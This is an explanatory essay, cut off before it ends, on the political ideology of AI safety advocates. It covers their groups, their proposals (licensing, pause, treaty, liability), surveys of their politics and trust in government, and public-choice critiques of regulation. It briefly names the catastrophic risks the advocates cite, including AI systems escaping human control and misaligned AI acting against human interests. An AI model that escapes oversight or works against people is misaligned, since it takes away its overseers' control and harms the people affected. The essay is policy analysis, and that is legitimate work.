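# The political ideology of AI safety advocates and its influence on their proposals for governing AI

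## Who AI safety advocates are, what they propose and what counts as ideology

AI safety advocates are people who argue, in public or in policy work, for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from engineered pandemics to AI systems that escape human control. The worst are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Many advocates want governments to license, inspect, slow down or stop AI developers. Critics on the left and the right say these proposals reflect politics as much as any judgement about risk. Their most common charge is that advocates trust governments to use power over AI well.

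People disagree about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias and breaches of privacy. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but in practice often reserve the term for catastrophes. The dispute over ideology is mostly about people who use the term in this narrower sense.

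### The groups

The oldest group is the rationalist community, centered on the web forum LessWrong. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members wanted faster technological change and fewer political and biological limits on the individual. Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice on the list as a teenager. Around 1998 he wanted humanity to reach the Singularity, when superhuman intelligence remakes the world, "as fast as possible". By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt.

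Effective altruism (EA) is both the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good and the network of people who take that idea seriously. It grew out of philosophy circles in Oxford and first focused on giving to people in extreme poverty. Over time its leading figures gave more weight to animals and to future people. Preventing extinction became a higher priority for them because extinction would rule out all future lives, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat of the coming century. Much of the movement's influence comes from money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has put more than $530 million into the field since 2016, by Justen's count. Justen discloses that it also funds the journalism centre where he works. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*,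 an essay from spring 2026, says that AI safety and effective altruism are different but "deeply entangled", with shared donors and conferences.

Rationalists and effective altruists have argued with each other for years, though outsiders tend to treat them as one bloc. Lately they have argued over Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. People close to Yudkowsky tend to think Anthropic is hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while people close to Open Philanthropy are more likely to see it as a cautious developer that can set standards for other companies and warn of dangers from inside the industry. The Open Philanthropy group also has closer ties to the company. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

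Academic researchers came into public view in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, endorsed a later one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other academics, who work on discrimination, labour conditions and similar harms, objected angrily that the pause letter gave speculative dangers priority over damage the industry was already doing. Bristow and colleagues think the split between an "ethics" camp and a "safety" camp is partly a caricature, since both want regulation and distrust the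 companies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the same statement, so laboratory leaders also count as safety advocates, though they are an awkward fit. Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI because they did not trust its leadership to take safety seriously enough. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told an earlier survey of safety experts that it was as if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Some laboratory staff have since left and joined the campaigners. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, signed up in September 2026 for an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser.

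Sanders and Bannon represent the newest arrivals, the populists of left and right. Their alliance dates from July 2025, when the tech right (the investors, founders and officials on the American right who favour fast AI development with little regulation) backed a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The right-wing half of this alliance speaks for religious voters, workers and parents. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quoted a conservative policy fellow who complained that the president's chief adviser on AI represented Big Tech against the party's own base. On the left, themayadecline (2026), an organiser who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election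 campaign for mayor of New York, says in the LessWrong post *I was Zohran's campaign manager* that AI safety is at its core a campaign to check corporate power, and treats any rule that really lowers existential risk as one that also lowers profits.

Populists such as Sanders and Bannon are AI safety advocates in the ordinary sense, because both have publicly warned of potentially catastrophic risks from AI and asked for safeguards against them. It is fair to question the label, since much of populists' support comes from worries about jobs, children and data centres, and Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. Their arrival makes it harder than it was in 2023 to defend any single description of the movement's politics.

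The opponents of AI safety advocates also disagree among themselves. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain divides participants in the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. Tech Policy Press' *The age of AI anxiety and the hope of democratic resistance* adopts his categories. Accelerationists want AI sooner and think regulation threatens liberty or favors incumbent firms. Skeptics doubt the grand claims of both accelerationists and safetyists.

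### What they ask for

The main proposals differ a good deal in how much they demand of the state:

- Transparency rules oblige developers to publish their safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents.
- Licensing requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a system above some threshold.
- Liability makes developers pay for the damage their systems do, often with compulsory insurance.
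- A pause stops the training of more powerful systems for a set period, or until developers meet some condition.
- A treaty commits several countries to common limits, with ways to check that each one keeps them.
- A single international project gives the most advanced research to one body under the joint control of several governments.
- Public ownership puts leading laboratories, or the computing power they need, partly or wholly in public hands.
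- Decentralised defence spreads AI and protective technology widely, so that no government or company can dominate everyone else.

Advocates combine these proposals freely, and some treat the milder ones as steps towards the stronger. The charge of excessive faith in government is plausible against licensing or an international project. It is much less plausible against liability, which relies on courts and insurers, and hardly plausible against decentralised defence, whose supporters tend to distrust all concentrated power.

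### Three senses of "ideology"

Critics who call the proposals ideological may be referring to advocates' political identity, institutional trust or moral outlook. Political identity is the party or label a person chooses, such as liberal, conservative or libertarian. Institutional trust is a person's view of which bodies deserve power, such as the state, firms, courts, international organisations or the public. Moral outlook is a person's view of whose interests count and how much, including the interests of people not yet born.

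Political identity is the easiest to ask about and perhaps the least informative. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark Transformer repeats, that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. Leicht, a commentator who wants safety advocates and the tech right to strike a deal, writes in *The Devil You Know* that safety advocates are perhaps the least left-aligned of the tech right's adversaries, and the most favourable to technology. Where people place the movement seems to depend heavily on their own politics.

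The example of Sanders and Bannon suggests that trust in institutions does more to explain what people ask for. Both men attacked the power of AI billionaires at the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington on 15 September 2026, but they proposed different policies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. According to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), Sanders looked to Congress to act, while Bannon preferred executive action by the president because legislation would be complicated and slow. Two politicians with voters to please are thin evidence, and Bannon had an obvious reason to favour a president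 from his own side. Still, it makes sense that people who share an alarm can choose different remedies because they trust different institutions.

Moral outlook matters most for effective altruists. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety camp's research agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people and with future generations, whereas the ethics camp gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Concern for the far future greatly raises the stakes, but someone who cares only about people alive today also has good reason to object to a technology that might kill them all.

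The three senses are easiest to tell apart in libertarians who want AI development stopped. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and begins with the idea that all taxation rests on the threat of force. He then asks for an international treaty that would confine the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons. He connects the two positions by asking how far a harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who know the danger, he would, by strong default, leave the matter to them and the seller. If it might kill a bystander, as cigarette smoke might, cities and countries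 can regulate it as they like. A product that kills people on the other side of the planet calls for treaties, and he believes superhuman AI is such a product. He gives the state a large role because of that factual belief, without changing his general view of government. In his earlier call for a halt, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) refused to make an exception for governments or their militaries, which would be odd if he assumed that states are benign.

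Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he argues that a free market needs people to pay for the damage they cause to others. Insurance pools the risk for people who might cause more damage than they could pay for alone. It fails when the damage is the end of the world, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A policy against that event would therefore be nearly free and would deter nobody. Soares would instead have AI companies pay everyone they endanger in advance for the risk to their lives, and a company that couldn't afford to do so would have to stop.

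He doesn't think the world can organise such a scheme, and he advocates a global shutdown that states would enforce. He turns to governments "as a last resort", after years of unsuccessful technical research, and doubts that they will succeed. His proposal relies heavily on the state even though he has little trust in it.

Two colleagues from one small institute can't show how common this combination is. They were also writing partly to persuade readers with libertarian sympathies, which gave them a reason to stress their own. But they do show that a person's politics can't be inferred from the size of the intervention they want. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of inferring a proposal's assumptions from its author's politics. Soares may distrust governments, but a shutdown enforced by governments still depends on them behaving tolerably well.

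### The critique, and two questions it raises

Critics can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and that companies have poor incentives to prevent one, yet still doubt that governments would do better. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI regulation is unsafe*, argues that officials have little reason to attend to existential risk because nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and beyond the next election. They have strong reasons, however, to want AI for their armies and to do favours for well-organised groups. Giving them control could therefore slow useful applications and leave the most dangerous ones untouched. *Misalignment by design*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, goes further and argues that governments will find AI too tempting not to exploit for political gain. The inference from "this is dangerous" to "the state must control it"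 thus depends on the premise that government will use its new power for the purpose the advocates intended. Critics call that premise ideological because, as they see it, advocates start from it and rarely argue for it.

A reader who replied to Tabarrok thought this too pessimistic. The reader argued that a state could do very little to restrict commercial laboratories and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of military AI is not really a reason to oppose restrictions on the laboratories. Restricting them might also slow the military work, since much of the basic science happens there.

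That exchange is about whether regulation would work, but much of the argument over ideology is about where the proposals came from: who thought of them, who funded them, and what those people already believed. Whether a proposal is sound depends instead on how likely the danger is, how far the measure would reduce it, what its drawbacks are, and how it compares with the available alternatives. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy.

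Some critics on the left come close to making this mistake. They trace the concern with AI catastrophe to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly), and some say these movements have roots in eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who worry about it believe. That reply is logically sound. For the same reason, it would be wrong to dismiss arguments from Tabarrok or a free-market institute as what such people always say.

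Origins still matter for two reasons. First, most people cannot check an estimate of AI risk themselves and have to rely on those who study the subject. If those experts mostly came from the same movement and were funded by the same donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Second, knowing the origins helps readers find premises that nobody defended because everyone involved already held them. Trust in government could well be one of these premises. That depends partly on advocates' political beliefs, which several surveys have covered.

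## What surveys show about the politics of AI safety advocates

Surveys suggest that most AI safety advocates are left of centre and that hardly any are conservative. Libertarians are a small minority among effective altruists and a large one among rationalists. The surveys are much more informative about political identity than about which institutions people trust, but the few results on trust suggest that respondents don't think well of government.

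These surveys sampled effective altruists, readers of rationalist websites, and researchers in AI alignment (the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend), rather than AI safety advocates specifically. Many of these people are advocates, but many are not. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, only 24% of respondents counted themselves as members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta".

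### Political labels

The best evidence on effective altruists comes from the EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Seventy per cent placed themselves left of centre, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% right of centre, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

Fewer people chose "left" in 2024 than in 2022, and more chose "centre-left". About 40% fewer people took the 2024 survey, so one reader suspected that leftists had quit over the movement's recent scandals. The organisers checked this by matching people across the two surveys through their accounts or email addresses. Of the 228 traceable people who had answered "left" in 2022, 154 gave the same answer in 2024 and 61 had moved to the centre-left. Of the 292 traceable people who started on the centre-left, 32 had moved to the centre and only 7 to the left.

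People on the left were only slightly more likely to drop out between the surveys (77%) than people on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%). Most of the change therefore seems to come from people who stayed and now describe themselves differently. This conclusion is tentative because the organisers could trace only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents, and people counted as dropouts may have left the movement, skipped a survey or entered a new email address. Dropout was highest on the right and centre-right, at around 85%, but those two groups had only 79 people between them in 2022.

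Rationalists are harder to classify politically. LessWrong's unofficial census, held in most years, asks respondents to pick the political label that fits them best. According to *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest group that year, with about a third of the answers. Liberals overtook them in 2023 and stayed ahead in 2024.

| LessWrong census | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
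| People who took part | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Liberal | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
| Socialist | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Conservatives (number of people) | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The organiser blamed the 2022 result on a mistake in the form, which let people write in their own label and so may have drawn votes away from the liberals. The mistake can't fully explain the result, because libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55 if all ten people who wrote in a label had chosen "liberal" instead. The small sample is probably a better explanation. Across the three years, probably between a quarter and a third of respondents were libertarians, several times their share in the EA Survey.

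Few of these libertarians seem to be Republicans. In the 2022 census, 36 Americans gave their party as Democratic and one supported the Libertarian Party. The write-up gives the number of Republicans as two in one place and seven in another.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with rationalists, have similar politics. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) drew on 5,975 responses, far more than any recent LessWrong census. Only 7.4% of respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier. In one round of the survey, nearly 70% placed themselves in the left half of the political scale, and readers who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest. But this audience is only loosely connected with AI safety. In 2025, about one in eight respondents firmly identified as rationalists, and about the same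 share firmly identified as effective altruists.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the survey closest to the technical side of AI safety. It was carried out for the technology company AE Studio and covered about 125 alignment researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Of the respondents, 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Roughly 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. Many of the others described their politics in their own words, so it would be wrong to treat the remaining 45% as a centrist or right-wing bloc.

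### Comparison with similar people

The American public is much further to the right than AI safety advocates. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024) surveyed about 3,300 adult citizens in November and December 2024 and found 26% on the left or centre-left, 24% in the centre, 34% on the right or centre-right, and 15% unsure. Among people who earned at least $100,000, 31% were left of centre and 40% right of centre, so high income doesn't explain why the advocates lean left.

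But the general public is a poor comparison group for effective altruists, who are young and highly educated. The average respondent to the 2024 EA Survey was 32. Of those who named a university, nearly 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30% one in the top 25. One might expect such people to lean left whatever they thought about AI or charity.

Age and education explain some of the gap, but apparently not most of it. By one count, 77% of the EA Survey's American respondents leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. The ratio of liberals to conservatives is about 1.5 to 1 among Americans aged 18 to 29 (about 34% to 23%) and about 1.3 to 1 among people with postgraduate degrees (36% to 27%).

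The comparison isn't quite fair, because it considers age and education separately. Young people with postgraduate degrees from famous universities are presumably more liberal than either young people or postgraduates in general. The comparison also leaves out religion and occupation. Nearly two thirds of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual, and about half worked or studied in computing. The sex ratio probably makes effective altruists less liberal, since over two thirds of those in the survey were men, and young men tend to be less liberal than young women. The best comparison might be with secular academics or software engineers in their early thirties. Berg and colleagues compare the shortage of conservatives in alignment research to the one in universities and worry that it will cause similar problems as researchers become more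 involved in policy.

The movement's politics may also explain some of its demographics. If effective altruism appeals to liberals for reasons unrelated to age, it will attract more young people, because young people are more likely to be liberal. Adjusting for age would then understate that appeal.

Even simple comparisons between surveys can go wrong when their questions are worded differently. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post, compares Astral Codex Ten readers with respondents to a long-running survey of American adults. The author had to convert a ten-point political scale to a seven-point one, and admits that the method was statistically unsound. The blog's readers also seem less worried about AI than the public in the post's charts, because the national survey asked about AI taking people's jobs, whereas the blog's survey asked about existential risk.

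### Trust in government and the value of liberty

Someone's position on a left-right scale is a poor guide to whether they trust the state. In the 2022 LessWrong census, the average respondent wanted fairly open immigration (4.1 on a scale where 5 meant open borders) and leaned towards a basic income (3.7 out of 5), but was slightly below neutral on raising taxes (2.7) and the minimum wage (2.8). Effective altruists, too, seem often to combine left-of-centre politics with a liking for markets. Many would rather tax carbon than ban petrol cars, and would rather let developers build more homes than require the homes to be cheap. This is an impression from inside the movement, which the EA Survey can't confirm because it has only one question on politics.

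The 2023 LessWrong census asked respondents to rate statements about institutions from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for stronger agreement. "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" averaged 2.0 among 394 people. A statement that government regulation makes financial markets work well and fairly averaged 2.8, just below neutral. Support was much stronger, at 4.5, for a press that is independent of government and can act as a check on it. A year later, the census asked whether power should be more centralised or more dispersed. Of the 215 people who answered, 61% leaned towards dispersal and 8% towards centralisation.

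This is the best survey evidence here on whether people around AI safety have too much faith in government, and it suggests they don't. The evidence is limited, though, because someone can think officials are bad at weighing costs and benefits and still expect them to use power over AI for its intended purpose. Respondents who rate the government poorly might also rate AI companies even lower, which would give them a consistent reason to support regulation. Without the public's answers to the same statements, it is hard to know whether 2.0 is unusual. The published averages also combine people who work on AI alignment with people who read LessWrong for other reasons.

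Berg and colleagues came at the subject through moral values. They used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which explains people's moral judgements by a small number of underlying concerns. Their version had three:

- Traditionalism covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability.
- Compassion covers empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people.
- Liberty covers personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to keep one's wealth.

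The alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, as their politics would suggest. Their liberty scores roughly followed a bell curve, tilted slightly towards valuing liberty more, so they don't share one view of how far the state should interfere in people's lives.

In the same survey, more than 60% of the researchers agreed that they currently supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg and colleagues used a random forest, a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each person's answer from their personality and moral scores. The liberty score contributed more than any other trait to predicting answers to the statement about a pause.

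That is some evidence that political values influence what people want done about AI. However, a measure of importance in a random forest shows only how useful a trait was for prediction, not whether people with that trait were more or less likely to support a pause. The published result therefore doesn't establish that people who prize liberty were less likely to support one, though that is the natural guess. With about 125 people and a long list of traits, the ranking could also change in a new sample. The statement didn't mention who would enforce a pause, so a respondent might have had in mind a treaty, a national law or a voluntary agreement among companies. Berg and colleagues suggest asking researchers next how they would react to a government-enforced pause, which would bear much more directly on the dispute over ideology.

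In an older survey, from 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted particular bodies to manage AI in the public interest. The researchers had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. People may therefore trust a body like the United Nations while distrusting an army. But the survey covered machine-learning researchers in general and took place three years before ChatGPT, so it isn't a reliable guide to what safety advocates think now.

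### Who answered

The recent community surveys relied on volunteers. The EA Survey's organisers say nobody knows the make-up of the movement, so they can't tell how representative their respondents are. They suspect that the survey misses many less committed people. LessWrong's census depends heavily on who sees the link. In 2023, 76% of respondents found it on LessWrong itself and 17% on the chat service Discord.

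Berg and colleagues also found almost all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, where they promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible person. Alignment researchers who never visit the site had little chance of taking part, so the survey is not fully independent of the LessWrong census. The LessWrong and effective altruism (EA) communities overlap too. In 2024, 26% of the census's respondents said they belonged to the EA community and 31% said "sorta". These surveys all found few conservatives, but their respondents are partly the same people.

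Two surveys of what seems to be the same group can also produce conflicting results. AE Studio's companion survey of effective altruists, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, found them lukewarm about longtermism. In the comments, a critic with data from the EA Survey objected that highly engaged effective altruists do favour longtermist causes, while the less engaged prefer causes with nearer benefits. The reply was that AE Studio's sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged people. The critic pointed out that the EA Survey had more of them, including over 500 who worked for EA organisations, and said that the pattern still held. If researchers can't agree on how much the movement supports longtermism, which is central to its moral outlook, small differences in survey results on its party politics deserve little weight.

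Surveys are still needed, though, because even insiders can misjudge what their peers believe. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers for their own opinions and for predictions of their colleagues' opinions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, within five years, but wrongly thought their colleagues did. The people who write the most can also give a misleading idea of what everyone else believes. Comments on Scott Alexander's blog led him to expect readers to demand harsh punishments for crime, but 86% of those who took the survey wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence.

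For the same reason, the average respondent's politics may differ from those of the people who draft AI policy. Nine people in the 2024 LessWrong census worked for a government, and the AE Studio survey was aimed at technical researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky would count as one respondent among hundreds, although his proposals have had far more influence than most. All these surveys took place before left-wing and right-wing populists joined forces over AI regulation in July 2025. They found few conservatives in the older communities, but that finding can't be extended to everyone who now campaigns for AI safety.

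The published results also omit the most useful comparison for the argument over ideology, which is whether liberals support licensing, a pause or a treaty more than libertarians who think AI equally dangerous. If they did, political identity would account for some support that beliefs about risk could not explain. Berg and colleagues have released their anonymised data, including each person's politics, liberty score and opinion of a pause, so anyone can try a rough version of this comparison. Because the sample includes only four conservatives, it would mainly have to compare progressives with the many people who chose some other label.

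## Whether the proposals assume a benevolent government

Critics say that AI safety advocates trust governments to use power over AI as intended. This benevolent-government assumption bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

- Officials mean well, so they will try to reduce the danger.
- Officials are competent enough to succeed.
- The power will stay in good hands under later governments.
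- The result will be better than leaving AI companies alone.

How much goodwill and skill a proposal requires from government depends on what officials would have to do. A law that makes companies publish their safety test results needs little of either, because journalists and outside researchers can read the results too. A licensing agency needs a lot of both for as long as it exists, because its staff must decide which systems are too dangerous to release. A pause takes less technical skill, because forbidding all training above a certain size is easier than judging each system, but governments would have to resist exempting their own projects. A single international laboratory would need goodwill and skill from several governments and all their successors.

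The proposals don't require officials to be benevolent, as long as their incentives point in roughly the right direction. A mayor might clean up a river only to win votes, for example. Public choice theory is the economic study of how voters, politicians and officials respond to such incentives. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, uses it to argue against a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes the theory as a way to work out what regulation is likely to achieve, which may differ from what anyone intended.

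### Short horizons

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI regulation is unsafe* applies the same theory to existential risk. His first premise is that politicians neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election. He supports this mainly with analogies, such as governments leaving large debts to future generations and subsidising fossil fuels instead of adopting a carbon tax. He also thinks nuclear technology shows governments' priorities, because they regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry is now worse than stagnant, but raced each other to build nuclear weapons.

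Commenters on LessWrong objected that Tabarrok had judged governments but not companies. One of them, cousin_it, asked why companies that care about next quarter's profit should be trusted if governments can't be because they think in election cycles. Tabarrok answered that companies handle the future better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. The commenter replied that this argument went too far, because if representatives followed only their own interests, they would obey the highest bidder and elections would be pointless.

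The farmer example shows how markets can reward patience, but it doesn't apply well to catastrophes. The price of a farm reflects damage to its own soil, but not poison that runs into the neighbours' wells, unless somebody can make the farmer pay for it. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the neighbours' position, and, as Soares noted of insurance, extinction would leave nobody to collect. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but asks whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

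The evidence so far is mixed. Tabarrok wrote in April 2024 that no government was seriously considering rules on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on their own against human interests. That same month, the US Commerce Secretary appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to a senior post at the government's new AI Safety Institute. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted transparency laws for AI developers, all with Anthropic's support. So politicians do sometimes act on distant dangers, perhaps because voters are already worried about them. But transparency laws require governments to give up very little, so they don't test Tabarrok's claim that states will refuse to restrain themselves when military advantage is at stake.

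### Organised interests

Tabarrok's second premise is that governments favour small, well-organised groups over everyone else. Suppose a rule is worth a million dollars to each of a hundred companies and costs every American thirty cents. The companies will lobby for it, and hardly anyone else will notice. Economists say such rules have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

His evidence is a 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified. One senator asked about royalties for local news media, and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's view that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

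Ball described how such interests might take over an AI regulator in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024). He used SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that the governor later vetoed, as a template. His argument assumes only that AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically powerful groups over the next ten or twenty years and that regulators respond to political pressure. He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division, a small agency proposed in the bill, whose main job would be to receive and file safety certificates.

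If no catastrophe seems close, the agency's staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, many parents start teaching their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions press legislators to act. The agency has no authority over education, but it does regulate the models the parents are using. Its staff re-examine the certificates and question whether the developer really allowed a "reasonable margin of safety", a phrase vague enough to dispute. They demand internal records and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers. Everyone in the story acts sensibly, yet an agency meant to prevent catastrophes ends up protecting public schools from competition.

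One of Ball's readers shared his worry but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if there were a scandal about AI and no agency existed, politicians would panic and pass a law that would probably be broader and worse than a minimal one passed now.

Ball's later paper cites a Nevada bill as an example of the idea that licensed professionals should have to review AI work that competes with their own. Professions can evidently ask a legislature for protection before an AI regulator exists, so Ball's story is a better argument against vague standards and wide discretion than against every possible agency. Amodei's proposal takes account of this danger. It would let the government block an AI model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three, and it includes protections against political favouritism.

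Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies or another organised interest. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation of an industry "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Capture can happen without bribery, because regulators often depend on companies for technical knowledge and may hope to work for them one day.

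Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" adds a role for sincere campaigners. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because a ban removed their legal competitors. An essay by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. Strict rules would burden small companies more than large ones, and public fear of AI would make the large companies' support look public-spirited. The essay also suggests that the leading companies might welcome a law that held back their rivals because they face strong competition. Five or six companies have taken turns leading the technology, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

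The theory is plausible, but most of the evidence so far suggests that companies want weaker rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which would include a law severely weakened by lobbyists. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers don't matter much when a training run already costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers had yet to make money from their products and so had no market to protect, a reason that no longer holds.

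The sample was small, and people who work at think tanks and universities may be quicker to notice lobbying against rules than lobbying for them. But the finding fits other evidence. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation that would shut out competitors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that "regulation stifles innovation" was one of the most common arguments used to justify capture. Left-wing and free-market critics both warn of capture, but left-wing critics fear that companies will weaken or block regulation, while free-market critics fear that companies will use it to shut out competitors.

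### Environmental law as a precedent

Tabarrok expects advocates to reply that they are trying to change what governments want. He answers that even a very successful campaign can backfire. The environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He regards this as about the most that AI safety lobbyists could hope to achieve, because the law restrained the government itself and is still powerful.

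Tabarrok thinks NEPA now harms the environment. By his account, oil and gas projects and highways have exemptions, while solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail do not. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than clean energy start-ups. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for, but other interests gradually began using those powers for their own purposes. He expects the same to happen with AI licensing, because it would require permits for models much as NEPA does for construction.

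Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he had lost faith in the kind of regulation being proposed at the time, replied that he doesn't want more AI regulation in general. He wants specific rules that would work if governments implemented them well, but he worries that governments might not do so. Tabarrok answered that campaigns for specific rules have side effects too, because an advocate who frightens legislators to get one good rule passed also helps others who want to restrict AI for their own reasons.

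The NEPA comparison is stronger on exemptions than on delay. Tabarrok would call an AI law that merely delayed everything a failure, but it would give people who want a pause much of what they asked for. Exemptions should worry them far more. A law that burdened universities and small companies but exempted the armed forces and the largest laboratories would leave the most dangerous work untouched, and might even help it by removing competitors.

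Kokotajlo shares that fear. In 2024 he thought the rules then under discussion, mostly tests of a model followed by safety measures, could easily turn into a pause that spared the big companies. A complete pause appeals to him because companies would find it harder to capture than a more nuanced rule. His argument for simple rules comes from distrust of government. But a simple rule is also blunt, and does more damage if the danger turns out to be small.

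### Competence and later governments

Well-meaning officials could still regulate AI badly. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post from inside the rationalist community, gives fictional examples. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work instead on the model's slightly worse recognition of faces with tattoos and piercings, because an outdated rule requires it. In another, a regulator refuses computing power to a small group that studies how AI systems work internally, while approving requests from arms companies whose staff know how to fill in the forms.

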